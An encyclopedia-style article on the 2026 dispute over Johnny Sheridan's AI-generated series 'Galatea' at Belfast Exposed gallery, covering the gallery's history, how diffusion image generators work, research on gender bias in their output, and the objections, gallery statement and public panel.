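# The 2026 dispute over AI-generated images at the Belfast Exposed gallery

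## Belfast Exposed and Northern Ireland's earlier disputes over AI art

In the summer of 2026 Belfast Exposed, a photography gallery in Belfast, Northern Ireland, showed *Galatea*, a series of AI-generated images by a recent graduate, Johnny Sheridan. Other photographers and artists objected that such images did not belong in a photography gallery, campaigners called for a boycott, and the gallery defended its choice. *Galatea* was part of *Beneath the Surface*, a group show by nine graduates of Ulster University's Master of Fine Arts (MFA) course in photography, and the dispute concerned only Sheridan's work, according to Creative Bloq's *Everyone in this AI art row has a point* (2026). The show ran from 4 June to 23 July, according to Belfast Photo Festival's *Beneath The Surface* (2026), which lists the artist as Jonathan Sheridan. Press coverage continued into August, after the show had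 closed.

An AI-generated image is made without a camera, by software that has learned from a great many captioned pictures to produce new ones. A person gives this software, called an image generator, a prompt made up of words and sometimes reference pictures. Developers collect much of the training data, the captioned pictures the generator learns from, by scraping, which is the automated copying of material from websites, usually without asking the owners. Objectors in Belfast complained that no camera was involved and that the generators used work whose makers had neither given permission nor been paid.

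### From a one-off exhibition to a public gallery

The name Belfast Exposed was first used for an exhibition. In the summer of 1983 a small group of local photographers put up posters asking the people of Belfast for pictures of their city, with entry open to all. *A Tool for Social Change* (Bertrand, 2015), a history of the organisation, notes that the poster made only one recommendation, that prints should measure at least eight inches by five. Danny Burke, a teacher and trade unionist who led the effort, valued photographs more for their content than for their artistic or technical merit. The exhibition opened on 17 October with about 200 pictures at Conway Mill, between the Falls and Shankill Roads in west Belfast.

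Northern Ireland was then in the middle of the Troubles, the conflict between mainly Catholic nationalists and mainly Protestant unionists that began in the late 1960s and lasted some thirty years. Ten republican prisoners had died on hunger strike in 1981. People elsewhere knew Belfast largely from news pictures of violence. According to 1854 Photography's *Belfast Exposed*, Burke wanted to show the city "from the inside" instead of through the lenses of visiting press photographers. The contributors covered the trouble on their streets as well as everyday life. In about 1986 the group listed vandalism and joyriders among their subjects, along with the marathon, the pubs, the cemeteries and the swans on the river Lagan.

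The founders had planned a single exhibition. It then travelled to community centres around Belfast, to Dublin (where the poet Seamus Heaney opened a showing in 1984), to London at the invitation of the Greater London Council, and to Geneva and Moscow. The first Arts Council grant, in 1985, paid for premises and a darkroom. By January 1986 the organisation employed ten photographers, who ran workshops for community groups and continued to document the city.

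According to Bertrand's history, Burke left in 1995, unhappy that the organisation was becoming an institution, and warned that funders would not pay for community photography they thought subversive. In 2000 a new board took over from the founders, and the organisation began to receive larger sums from European peace funds, the Arts Council of Northern Ireland and Belfast City Council. Publicity leaflets that had described a "community photography resource centre" now described a centre of excellence for contemporary photography. Sean McKernan, one of the founders, compared the change to going from rock and roll to jazz. Frankie Quinn, a former member who ran a small documentary gallery nearby on almost no public money, told Bertrand in 2015 that Belfast Exposed did art photography while his own gallery did "people photography", and that Belfast Exposed had all the funding.

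That quarrel was more than a decade old when *Galatea* went up, and it had nothing to do with AI. But it shows that local photographers already felt they had a stake in what the gallery exhibited and how it spent its grants. A photographer who falls out with Belfast Exposed has few comparable places to go. e-flux, an art listings and publishing platform, describes it as Northern Ireland's first dedicated photographic gallery, and 1854 Photography names the Arts Council and the City Council as its main funders.

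Belfast Exposed has continued its community work alongside its exhibitions. In an account signed by its chief executive, Deirdre Robb, in April 2023, the gallery reported more than 100 community photography projects in the previous year, with particular attention to mental health. Its Viewpoint programme uses photography as a kind of therapy. Participants need only a smartphone, and the programme aims to distract them from distress, build their confidence and open conversations that are otherwise hard to start. The gallery has elsewhere counted over 2,000 participants in a single year. Robb's account emphasises the physical act of taking a picture, including going out, looking and attending to the moment behind the camera, which typing a prompt mostly does not involve.

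Belfast Exposed holds an archive of over one million negatives and slides by professional and amateur photographers "in trust for the community", according to its *Archive* page. The Heritage Fund's *Rediscovered Memories* page records a public heritage grant of £49,500 that helped open up the collection. Since 2010 the gallery has also commissioned artists to make new work from it. In February and March 2026 it showed a film and installation by Trish Morrissey, which Close's *Trish Morrissey presents new film and installation at Belfast Exposed* (2026) describes as exploring "questions of memory, authorship and the interpretation of archival material".

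### Why the venue was sensitive

A documentary photograph carries weight partly because somebody witnessed what it shows. The founders of Belfast Exposed relied heavily on this. They presented their pictures as the real Belfast and called themselves amateurs with some pride, because it distinguished them from the professionals who flew in. Larry Speight, a contributor to the group's 1985 magazine, hoped the photographs would free people from "the servility of illusions". An AI-generated image has no such witness. Its maker may have lived in Belfast for a lifetime, but the picture derives from training data made up of existing images, which for a much-photographed conflict would presumably include the press pictures that Burke wanted to answer.

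The argument has limits when applied to the work actually shown, *Galatea*, which tells the story of an invented man and his robot girlfriend. It was not presented as a record of events in Belfast, so it could not misreport the city as the founders thought the press had done. The history explains why people minded AI-generated images being shown at the gallery, but it does not establish that the images deceived anybody.

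The founding tradition gives some support to the gallery as well as to the objectors. In an early text, which Bertrand quotes under the name O'Reilly, the organisation said, "We make a point of turning nothing away." The founders were proud that nobody had censored the exhibition, and that history gives the gallery some reason to resist a demand to take work down. Burke, the founder with the strongest political views about what photography was for, urged community photographers in about 1995 to take up digital photography and computer imagery, provided the technology served the democratising of the media and the people on its margins. Nobody put the 2026 dispute in those terms, but the two sides would have disagreed about whether an image generator meets that condition.

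Belfast also has a tradition of distrusting unaltered photographs. During the Troubles, Victor Sloan distorted photographs and added layers to them. The Ulster Museum's exhibition *Against the Image*, staged with the Belfast Photo Festival, contrasted this practice with the pictures of visiting photojournalists, which audiences often took as accurate and trustworthy. Sloan still started from photographs, whereas someone using an image generator does not have to.

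Like Sheridan, Khaled Barakeh has shown AI-generated images in a Belfast arts venue. For *A Missing Camera*, shown at the MAC arts centre, Barakeh used AI to make 32 small pictures from the testimonies of people in Northern Ireland's asylum system. Barakeh said the project used AI because no camera had been present at the moments these people described. Whether one finds that reason persuasive or alarming, the project is much closer to documentary than *Galatea*, a satire about a robot, and raises the question about bearing witness more sharply.

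### The yearly graduate show

*Galatea* came to Belfast Exposed through its exhibition of Ulster University's MFA photography graduates, which the gallery describes as an annual collaboration with the university's Belfast School of Art (Belfast Exposed, 2024). The gallery's page for the 2023 edition, *Else Time* (Belfast Exposed, 2023), describes it as the fourth in a row, so the run began in 2020. Fourteen artists took part in 2023, ten in 2024 and nine in 2026. The 2023 show was held in the upstairs rooms that the gallery traditionally gives to new talent, and it was the first exhibition for many of the graduates.

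The exhibitors come from a university course, so *Galatea* appears to have been shown as part of a year group's work, not because a curator went looking for AI art. The gallery is still responsible for what it hangs, but "Belfast Exposed promotes AI" is a strained description of an exhibition that also showed work by eight other people, among them Catherine Willis, David Wright and Sarah Beatty.

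The graduate show had also never been strictly limited to photographs. In 2023 Salena Swan exhibited digital paintings alongside photographs in a project about mental health that drew on a Japanese subculture, and Meg McWhirter redrew passport photographs by hand to give their sitters back some personality. A photographs-only rule would have excluded part of both projects. If *Galatea* crossed a line, the obvious candidate is therefore its use of a generator trained on scraped data, rather than the lack of a camera.

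### Broken cameras and a festival about horizons

*Beneath the Surface* was one of the featured exhibitions of the 2026 Belfast Photo Festival. Fast Forward's *Belfast Photo Festival 2026* (2026) describes the festival as the largest annual photography festival in the UK and Ireland, with over 30 venues. The year's theme was Horizons, which the organisers applied partly to photography itself. As image-making becomes more automated and AI-driven, they wrote in Belfast Photo Festival's *Featured Exhibitions* (2026), "questions of truth, materiality, authorship and trust come sharply into view".

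Most of the programme nonetheless used conventional methods. It included Thaddé Comar's documentary project on the 2019 Hong Kong protests and Laura Pannack's pictures of children walking home from school through gang territory in Cape Town. The installation that addressed the festival's theme most directly, *Camera Obsolete?*, opened at Belfast Exposed on 4 June, the same day as the graduate show.

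Visitors to the installation could bring an old camera or pick one of the hundreds on display, then take it apart or destroy it. They sorted the fragments and built them into new sculptures, which stayed on show and were to inform a permanent public sculpture for the city's Botanic Gardens. Anyone who preferred "resistance" could instead adopt an old camera, take it away and put it back to use. On its *Camera Obsolete?* page, Belfast Exposed presents the installation as a confrontation with the end of photography's mechanical era, and describes adopting a camera as a way to assert the value of photography as a physical medium "in an increasingly synthetic image culture". The installation ran until 4 July, overlapping for a month with *Galatea*, which was at the same address and stayed up for nearly three weeks longer.

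A photographer already worried about AI could easily have been upset to see people breaking up cameras and a graduate exhibiting pictures made without one. The festival's intention was plainly more ambivalent, as the question mark in the title and the option to rescue a camera suggest. The programme shows that the gallery and the festival had been publicly, and somewhat theatrically, raising questions since the beginning of June that people later put to the gallery in anger.

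### The Vault ban and the musicians' complaint

In December 2025 Vault Artist Studios, a Belfast collective that runs a popular Christmas market, told its traders that they could not sell AI-generated art or products. Around 80 artists had stalls at the two-day fair, where the organisers put up posters supporting human creativity with an "AI ban" logo. *Belfast artists ban 'cannibalising' AI art at festive market*, an agency report in The Star, gives their differing reasons for the ban.

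Jonathan Brennan, a visual artist and co-organiser, objected mainly that using AI meant jumping to a solution without the graft, discipline or happy accidents of the creative process, and found the result "kind of soulless". Brennan also said that people come to the market for handmade things they will not find anywhere else. Lee Boyd, the street artist and screen printer who came up with the ban, said that much of the work for illustrators and graphic designers had gone and that most artists would have noticed falling sales, for which he blamed AI. Boyd works in the trade, but he gave no figures, and art sales can fall for many reasons. A customer, the software engineer Matt McQuillan, raised the issue of permission, saying that AI art was "akin to stealing artists' work".

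The ban seems to have been simple to justify on the organisers' own terms, since a craft market promises its customers handmade goods and a stall of generated prints would break that promise. A gallery does not promise handmade work. It may show a picture to provoke argument, and visitors do not usually take the picture home. The reasons about handwork and customers therefore apply only weakly to Belfast Exposed. Those about income and permission still apply in full, because they concern how the generator was made and its effect on other people's livelihoods. One of the market's stallholders, the journalist and broadcaster Stuart Bailie, was selling photographs he had printed by hand from darkroom negatives, with, as he put it, "a lot of trouble and toil". For photographers like Bailie, the two sets of reasons were hard to separate.

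Northern Ireland's musicians had a similar grievance but proposed a different remedy. Charlene Hegarty became the Musicians' Union's first permanent officer in the region in late 2024. In *From Piracy to AI*, a guest post for Belfast's Oh Yeah Music Centre, she objected that companies were training music generators on real musicians' work, sometimes without their knowledge or consent. The post compares this with streaming. Services such as Spotify were celebrated for rescuing the record industry from piracy in the 2000s, but they pay so little per play that most working musicians barely notice the money. Hegarty feared that AI would repeat the pattern, with the rules settled only after the money had gone elsewhere.

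Yet Hegarty did not ask for a ban. The post described the technology as not the enemy and accepted that AI can help musicians with workflow, education or experiment. The union wanted consent, credit and fair pay for the people whose recordings go into the training data. By that standard, a generator trained on licensed work would be acceptable. Vault's rule would still exclude it, because Brennan's complaint about graft and discipline applies however the developers obtained their data. Opposition among the region's musicians continued after the summer. In November, McFee (2026) reported in *NI artists rage against the AI machine* on *The Old Town Project Vol. 1*, a release on the music site Bandcamp.

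## June 2026: the Galatea images and how such images are made

*Beneath the Surface* showed work by Conn McCarrick, David McKinney, Dominic McNamee, Joanne Mullin and Philip Gibson alongside that of Sheridan, Willis, Wright and Beatty. According to the exhibition text on Belfast Photo Festival's page, seeing is never neutral and reveals as much about the observer as about the observed. This theme is broad because it has to cover nine separate projects, but it suits *Galatea* rather well, since Sheridan's subject is a man who regards a machine as his girlfriend.

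The gallery also offered a free tour and discussion. Belfast Exposed's *MFA Panel Talk & Tour* lists Robb, the chief executive, with Wright, Mullin and Beatty. Sheridan was not on the panel. The choice of speakers is weak evidence, but it fits the impression that the gallery had not built the exhibition around its AI-generated images.

### A robot girlfriend in a cardboard box

In a description reprinted by Creative Bloq, the gallery calls *Galatea* an "AI based photographic work" about a failed romance in the near future between a man and his robotic AI girlfriend. In one picture, a green-haired woman in a yellow jumpsuit lies in a foam-lined cardboard box with "Galatea" printed on it. A man looks down at her, and a bulldog sleeps on the sofa behind him.

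The title comes from the Greek myth of Pygmalion. In the Roman poet Ovid's version, Pygmalion is a sculptor who is disgusted by the women around him, so he carves a woman out of ivory and falls in love with her. He dresses the statue and brings it presents. The goddess Venus answers his prayer by bringing it to life, and the couple marry and have a child. The woman never speaks in Ovid's version and has no name. Later writers called her Galatea.

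Sheridan kept Ovid's premise but changed the ending, in which the child is born. Another picture shows the same woman in a clothing shop with a bearded man, who is holding up matching children's jackets in yellow and green, but there is no child. According to the published caption, the man has "womb envy" (the psychoanalyst Karen Horney's term for men's envy of women's ability to bear children), while his girlfriend is sizing him up for "alignment with her unknowable AI intentions". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what people want from it, so the joke is that the robot is checking the man.

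The caption for the box picture places the series in the tradition of tableau photography, in which photographers stage scenes for the camera, often to tell a story. It says such photographs historically staged "morality and social order". One example is Oscar Rejlander's *The Two Ways of Life* (1857), which combined some thirty negatives into one crowded scene of a young man choosing between virtue and vice. Rejlander had to find models, pose them and join the negatives by hand. *Galatea* borrows the staged look and the moral but was made without models.

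Sheridan has listed further themes, including the effect of AI on employment and fears about the end of humanity. Employment is hard to find in either picture, but both clearly show the fantasy of a compliant partner who comes in packaging. The gallery presented the work with the question of whether AI "compounds misogyny or if it merely reflects it". The box caption goes further, describing the work as using image generators to make their own built-in biases visible. That is partly a factual claim about software, and testing it requires some understanding of how such images are made.

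### "Far more than pressing a button"

Sheridan worked as a psychologist before taking the MFA. The title of Digital Camera World's article *It took far more than pressing a button* repeats Sheridan's defence of the work. Its writer, a photographer who would like generative AI to disappear, agrees with that defence and argues that going back and forth with an image generator until it produces the picture one had in mind is a form of creativity. The writer is describing work with AI in general, however, and Sheridan's quoted defence does not include the steps taken, the number of attempts or an example of a prompt.

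The coverage also did not name the software. Creative Bloq calls it only general-purpose generative AI software. Generators differ in how they work and in how they depict people, and their developers change them often. Without the software's name, any technical description of *Galatea* can only explain how such images are typically made.

The claim that the images took "far more than pressing a button" is still easy to believe. The woman has the same green hair and yellow clothing in both pictures, and keeping a character recognisable across generated images usually takes some effort. Without a log of prompts and rejected versions, readers can't tell whether the work took an afternoon or a year.

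### From noise to picture

Most recent image generators descend from diffusion models, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel made practical in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). Developers train them on very large numbers of captioned pictures. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. Many of the captions are text that website owners attached to their pictures for search engines and blind visitors, so their quality varies.

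During training, a program takes a picture and adds random noise to it, like the snow on an untuned television. It does so at many different strengths, from a faint speckle to a picture that has disappeared completely. With x for the original picture, e for the noise, and a for a number between 1 (no noise) and 0 (nothing but noise), the noisy picture z is

z = √a · x + √(1 − a) · e

The program then gives z to a neural network, a large adjustable formula with billions of internal settings, together with the noise level and the caption c. The network has to guess which noise was added. If f(z, a, c) is its guess, training adjusts the settings to make this quantity as small as possible:

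average of (e − f(z, a, c))²

The average runs over all the pictures, noise levels and random draws of noise.

Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.5, the noise drawn for it is −1, and a is 0.64. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1), or −0.2. If the network predicts −0.7 for the noise, its squared error is 0.09, and the resulting estimate of the original pixel is (−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7) / 0.8, or about 0.28. A correct prediction of −1 would give exactly 0.5. Predicting the noise therefore amounts to predicting the original picture, and to do that well when the image is very noisy, the network has to learn what pictures with a given caption tend to look like.

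Generating a new image runs this in reverse. The software starts with pure noise and uses the user's prompt in place of a caption. The network estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and they repeat this, typically twenty to fifty times. Broad shapes appear before details. There is no original picture to recover, so the result is an image that could plausibly have had the prompt as its caption. The same prompt produces a different picture if the starting noise is different.

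In practice the results of this basic procedure tend to follow the prompt too loosely. The usual remedy is guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). Developers leave the caption blank for a portion of the training examples, often about a tenth, so that the network also learns to guess noise without any description. At each step of generation the software makes both guesses and exaggerates the difference between them:

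guided guess = f(z, a, blank) + w · [f(z, a, c) − f(z, a, blank)]

The number w is the guidance strength. At w = 1 the blank guess cancels out and only the guess with the prompt remains. Stable Diffusion's usual setting was 7.5. If a pixel's guess is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a strength of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1, or 0.95. Higher settings produce pictures that match the prompt more obviously and resemble one another more.

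A generator can do all of this more efficiently on a compressed version of the picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion turned a 512-by-512-pixel picture into a grid with 48 times fewer numbers, worked on that grid, and expanded the result at the end. Without this step, ordinary home computers could hardly have run such a generator.

Newer generators have changed parts of the design. Stable Diffusion 3, which Esser and colleagues described in 2024, mixes a picture x and noise e along a straight line, z = (1 − t) · x + t · e, where t runs from 0 to 1. Its network learns to predict the difference e − x, the direction from picture to noise. Straighter paths allow the system to generate a picture in fewer steps. OpenAI departed further from the earlier design when it added image generation to its GPT-4o model in March 2025. It described the system as autoregressive, meaning that it produces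 a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, much as a chatbot produces words. Systems that combine language and images in this way are better at following long instructions and at changing one thing in a picture while leaving the rest alone. All these designs learn from a very large number of captioned pictures.

### Which choices Sheridan could make

For the clothing shop scene, somebody decided that there would be a shop, a couple and children's jackets, and that the jackets' colours would echo the woman's hair and clothes. Sheridan presumably put most of this into words. With many generators, Sheridan could also have supplied reference pictures, such as an earlier image of the woman to keep her face the same.

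The prompt cannot specify every detail. Unless it gives the woman's age, figure and expression, the software fills them in, along with the light, the shelves and the folds of the cloth, based on patterns in its training data and the random start. The developer has also already decided which pictures to train on and which requests to refuse. Some systems also rewrite a prompt before the generator receives it. OpenAI made a similar change to its DALL·E 2 generator in July 2022, so that prompts that did not specify race or gender would produce a wider range of people. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were twelve times more likely to report seeing people of diverse backgrounds after the change. A user who typed "a firefighter" had no part in that decision and might not have known about it.

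The user then chooses again, since one prompt can yield dozens of candidates. Keeping one of them is a decision about the picture, though a different kind of decision from drawing it. The user can also mask an area, such as the man's left hand, and have the software regenerate only that, then change the rest in an ordinary editing program. Print size, paper, sequence and captions come last. The captions matter a good deal in *Galatea*, because few visitors would think of womb envy from the images alone.

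The human work is much easier to see in some artists' use of AI. Heer (2026), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, describes watching Paul Freeman at work during a residency at Calgary's Central Library. Freeman had instructed AI systems, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to write custom image software for him, though he had never opened a command-line window before. In August he was using the software inside Photoshop to produce successive variations of a scene full of insects. He started with a small image, divided it into four and slowly expanded each part, repeating the process as he worked towards a very large piece. He had worked similarly with photocopiers in the mid-1990s, enlarging sections of a collage until the machine's flaws became part of the picture. Freeman's method is not evidence of how Sheridan worked, but it shows that "made with AI" covers a wide range of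 labour and that a viewer cannot tell from a finished print where in that range it falls.

Whether such choices make someone the author of an image is a separate dispute. They matter to the question *Galatea* raises because they limit what the picture can reveal about the generator. The woman is in the box because Sheridan wanted her there, so that part of the picture is evidence of his satire and not of the generator's "attitudes". Only the details he left open could be evidence of those.

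### Does AI compound misogyny or reflect it?

Researchers have a measure called bias amplification that comes close to addressing the gallery's question. It is the amount by which a stereotype is stronger in a generator's output than in its training data, so a value of zero means the stereotype is equally strong in both.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 training pictures have captions containing the word "assistant", and 600 of them show women. A researcher prompts the generator 100 times for "an assistant at work", and 75 of the resulting images show women. The share of women has risen from 60 to 75 per cent, an amplification of 15 percentage points.

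Now suppose that half of those 1,000 captions mention gender, as in "a male assistant". People tend to mention gender when it is not what they expect, so these 500 pictures include more men than the rest, and only 240 of them show women. The other 500 captions just read "assistant", and 360 of the pictures with those captions, or 72 per cent, show women. The researcher's prompt did not mention gender either, so the fair comparison is with the 72 per cent. This reduces the amplification from 15 points to 3, even though the generator is the same.

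Seshadri, Singh and Elazar made this argument with real data in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). For roughly sixty occupations, they compared the gender split in pictures from Stable Diffusion with the split in the LAION training pictures whose captions named the same occupation. At first the generator appeared to amplify the stereotypes considerably. When they excluded captions that stated a person's gender and looked for captions worded more like their prompts, most of the apparent amplification disappeared, though some remained. The study tested a generator from 2022 and measured who appears in a picture of a nurse or an engineer, but did not examine how the generator portrays the women it produces.

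Other well-known figures from that period seem to contradict this, but they use a different baseline. In a 2023 Bloomberg investigation, *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse*, Nicoletti and Bass found that only about 3 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges showed women, while 34 per cent of American judges were women. This gap does not by itself establish that the generator increased the imbalance, because pictures of judges on the web may have been nearly as lopsided before the model was trained.

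There is good reason to think that online images distort the ages of women and men. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appeared younger than men across a very large set of occupations and social roles. US census figures showed no such systematic age gap in the workforce. A generator that faithfully reproduced those images would keep depicting women as younger than men, but would score zero for bias amplification.

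Amplification does happen, however. The training objective does not reward a network for exceeding the stereotypes in its data, since a network that predicted noise perfectly would reproduce the data's proportions exactly. But other steps that developers take before and after training can cause it. OpenAI reported in 2022 that when it filtered violent and sexual pictures out of DALL·E 2's training data, captions containing "woman" fell by 14 per cent and those containing "man" by only 6 per cent. Many of the sexual pictures on the web are of women, so removing them also removes women. OpenAI found that the filter, which was meant to protect people, had compounded some imbalances in the output, and it gave more weight to the remaining pictures to compensate.

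Guidance can have a similar effect because, in the idealised mathematics, it multiplies the prompt's influence. Suppose the invented generator from before shows women in half of its pictures when there is no prompt and in 72 per cent when the prompt is "an assistant at work". A guidance strength of 2 squares the odds of getting a woman, to (0.72 / 0.28)², or about 6.6 to 1. The share of women rises to 87 per cent, even though the network learned its data perfectly. Real generators follow this arithmetic only loosely, and the usual strengths are well above 2. Still, a setting that makes pictures more typical of the prompt can be expected to make the people in them more typical too.

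Later measurements confirm that the stereotypes persisted. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked beyond occupations to everyday activities, objects and settings. They wrote 3,217 prompts that did not mention gender and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five leading generators. After they removed images with no people or with people of different genders, almost 2.3 million remained. Women predominated in scenes of care and human contact, and men in technical work and physical labour. Women were also underrepresented in financial activities. The study did not compare the images with the generators' training data, so it cannot show whether the generators compounded the stereotypes in that data or only reflected them.

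*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), a companion study by Girrbach and several of the same colleagues, addresses the question more directly. They marked more than 276 million figures in a collection of some 400 million captioned pictures and labelled people's apparent gender and ethnicity. They then tested how well simple counts of how often women or men appear with a given concept predict the bias of models trained on data of this kind. The counts accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. This is strong evidence that most of the bias originates in the data, but weaker evidence about the size of the bias, because if a generator doubled every imbalance in the data, the counts would still predict its bias perfectly. The rest may come from indirect associations, errors in the automated labels, or amplification.

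On gender roles, the studies better support the "reflects" half of the gallery's question. But generators reflect captioned images on the web, which were already more stereotyped than the society they depict, and some of the generators' makers' choices add to the stereotyping. None of the figures can be applied directly to *Galatea*, because Sheridan's software is unknown and the generators available by June 2026 were newer than the ones in these studies.

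An image generator could produce equal numbers of male and female engineers and still be misogynistic, for example by showing the women undressed. When Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, tried the portrait app Lensa in 2022, 16 of her 100 AI-generated portraits were topless and another 14 put her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses, while the app portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts and explorers. This was one woman's experience with one app, which used Stable Diffusion, but it is closer to the subject of *Galatea* than the gender of judges in generated images is.

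"Compounds" could also refer to the effect of pictures on the people who see them, which the comparison with training data doesn't measure. In an experiment reported in *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault and colleagues had some participants search the web for pictures of occupations and others for written descriptions. Afterwards, those who had looked at pictures associated the occupations more strongly with one gender. The pictures were ordinary search results, so the finding applies to generated ones only by analogy. If it does apply, a generator could increase prejudice merely by repeating old stereotypes in great quantity, without exaggerating them.

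*Galatea* can illustrate these possibilities but cannot show which is right. To show what a generator does by default, an artist has to leave something open in the prompt and display the results without selecting among them. A work in a Sheffield exhibition came close to this with a harmless subject. According to Sheffield Hallam University's *in the ai of the beholder*, an artist named Robinson displayed the first forty-two images that Photoshop's Generative Fill tool produced for terms such as "UFO" and "Flying Saucer". Because these were the first forty-two, visitors could see what the software produced by default and how much the images varied, and an artist could use the same method with the term "robot girlfriend".

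Sheridan exhibited finished scenes instead, which work better as satire but are weaker evidence of what the software adds by itself. For example, the boxed girlfriend's yellow jumpsuit reminded a Digital Camera World writer of the film *Kill Bill*, in which Uma Thurman's character wears yellow for part of her revenge on the fellow assassins who tried to kill her. The writer wondered whether the software had drawn on the film. It may have, or Sheridan may have asked for a yellow jumpsuit because he thought it was funny to dress the girlfriend as an avenger.

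## July 2026: the objections, the gallery's reply and the public panel

The earliest firm date in the dispute is 22 July, when the gallery issued a public statement. *Galatea* had been on show for almost seven weeks by then. Belfast Photo Festival's *MFA Panel Talk & Tour* lists the tour by Robb and three of Sheridan's fellow graduates between events on 20 and 24 June, and contains no sign of a dispute. Complaints had presumably reached the gallery before it issued the statement, but neither of the two main accounts of the dispute gives a date for the first one.

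Those accounts come from Creative Bloq, a design news site, and Digital Camera World. The publisher Future owns both sites, and both drew on a BBC article in which Robb and Sheridan defended the work, so their agreement on a point is not strong confirmation of it. Digital Camera World wrote that the media had been in uproar "last week", which suggests that the story spread within days of reaching the press. Creative Bloq's longer article followed on 3 August.

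### What the objectors wanted

Creative Bloq names Chloe Austin and Brendan Harkin among the photographers and artists who objected, but paraphrases them rather than quoting them. They argued that AI-generated work has no place on the walls of a photography gallery. As reported, their objection is to where the images were shown, and it would leave Sheridan free to show them online or in a general arts centre.

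People the article does not name used harsher language. They accused Belfast Exposed of promoting "AI slop", a derogatory term for AI-generated material that looks careless and mass-produced, and called the decision to show the work "disgusting" and "vile". Unnamed campaigners demanded that the gallery remove the images and formally apologise, and called for a boycott. The article does not connect Austin or Harkin with those demands or insults.

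The demand for removal had little time to take effect. Belfast Photo Festival gave the exhibition's last day as 23 July, the day after the gallery's statement, and neither news site reports that the gallery took *Galatea* down early. Once the exhibition closed, only the apology and the boycott were still at issue.

Belfast Exposed relies heavily on public grants, so it would lose little money directly if visitors stayed away. Photographers who refused to exhibit there, or community groups who stopped working with it, could do more harm because the grants pay for that kind of activity, but they would lose opportunities too. In an earlier project, for example, the gallery spent several months with women from four community organisations, including the Falls Women's Centre and the Greater Village Regeneration Trust, who combined pictures from the archive with their own photographs. People like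 them had no part in choosing *Galatea*. Creative Bloq does not say how long the boycott was meant to last or what, apart from an apology, would have ended it.

Neither site quotes Ulster University, the gallery's funders or the other eight exhibitors. Whatever they thought of AI, the eight had reason to be unhappy, because a graduate show may be a photographer's first exhibition and the press coverage of this one was about someone else's pictures.

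### Did anyone count?

Creative Bloq concludes that "both sides in the Belfast row are arguing from principle, not bad faith". It does not say how many people were on either side, and neither it nor Digital Camera World cites a poll.

Online comments are a poor measure of public opinion, since angry people are more likely to write than indifferent ones. The Photographers' Gallery in London had a similar experience in March 2023, when it shared *Los Santos*, a computer-generated series by Mattia Dagani Rio, with its 285,000 Instagram followers. The series looks at gay and queer culture through the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. PetaPixel's *'This is Not Photography'* (2023) described the response as overwhelmingly negative, and the picture editor of the Sunday Times Magazine asked whether the page had been hacked. The commenters were probably a small fraction of the followers, and nobody knows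 what the rest thought.

The phrase "both sides" also leaves out commentators whose views were neither simply for nor against. Tom May, who wrote the Creative Bloq article, found Sheridan's images funny and thought-provoking but considered the artists' grievance legitimate. Digital Camera World's writer called the images bizarre and hated the thought of using generative AI, yet defended Sheridan's claim to have done creative work.

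### The statement of 22 July

According to Creative Bloq, the gallery's statement noted that "the views, themes and artistic approaches expressed are those of the individual artists". Arts organisations often publish disclaimers like this, and they make sense for opinions, since exhibiting *Galatea* doesn't mean that Belfast Exposed shares the views in it. But by including "artistic approaches", the gallery stretched the disclaimer to cover the use of an image generator, which was what the objectors were complaining about.

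The objectors have a good answer to this. They objected to the hanging of the pictures, which was the gallery's decision, even though Sheridan decided how to make them. Similarly, someone defamed in a reader's letter can sue the newspaper that printed it, even if a notice beside the letter says the opinions are the writer's own, because printing it was the newspaper's own act.

Because this was a graduate show, the university's examiners may in effect have decided who took part. Belfast Exposed could have argued that excluding one graduate for using an image generator would overrule the university that had just passed him. That would have been a better defence than the disclaimer, because it explains how the work came to be in the show.

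That defence would also have been awkward because the gallery had claimed credit for such shows before. Belfast Exposed's *Artist Talk* (2019) announced *Post Truth*, an exhibition by 19 artists who had completed the same course that year, as "curated by Deirdre Robb". Even a curator with a fixed list of exhibitors normally has some say in the choice of pictures, their placement and the wall text. Creative Bloq does not report who made those decisions in 2026. But the gallery did more than provide the space, since it had described *Galatea* to the public in its own words and its chief executive defended the work to the BBC.

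An organisation can refuse to endorse an artist's opinion and still take responsibility for choosing the work. Artichoke, an arts producer, did so when a text work by Nadina Ali drew racist abuse. The work was part of an outdoor exhibition on advertising sites, including one at Victoria Square in Belfast. Artichoke said publicly that it had selected ten artists from 450 submissions, that their works often expressed conflicting views, and that nobody had to agree with any of them. It also declared solidarity with Ali. That dispute was about a message, which is easier to defend on free speech grounds than a production method. Still, Artichoke's reply addressed its own decision, unlike the quoted part of Belfast Exposed's statement.

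### A panel without the artist

The gallery also organised a public panel. Creative Bloq says the gallery convened it two days after the statement, which would be 24 July, but *AI, Art & Society* (2026), the gallery's event page, gives the date as 30 July, from 6 to 7 pm. The gallery's date is the safer one, and it may have announced the panel on 24 July. The exhibition's scheduled run had ended a week before 30 July, so the pictures were probably no longer on display by then.

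Katy Radford chaired the panel. She directs the Office of Identity and Cultural Expression, a public body concerned with Northern Ireland's different cultural traditions. She already knew the gallery, and the Department for Communities' *Lyons launches photography exhibition exploring identity, belonging, and cultural heritage* (2026) pictures her there with Robb at a launch in April. The four speakers were Robb, Professor Donovan Wylie, who directs the MFA course, and two members (MLAs) of the Northern Ireland Assembly, the region's devolved legislature. Kate Nicholl chaired the Assembly's all-party group on artificial intelligence, and Sian Mulholland chaired its group on the arts. These groups bring together members with a shared interest but cannot make law.

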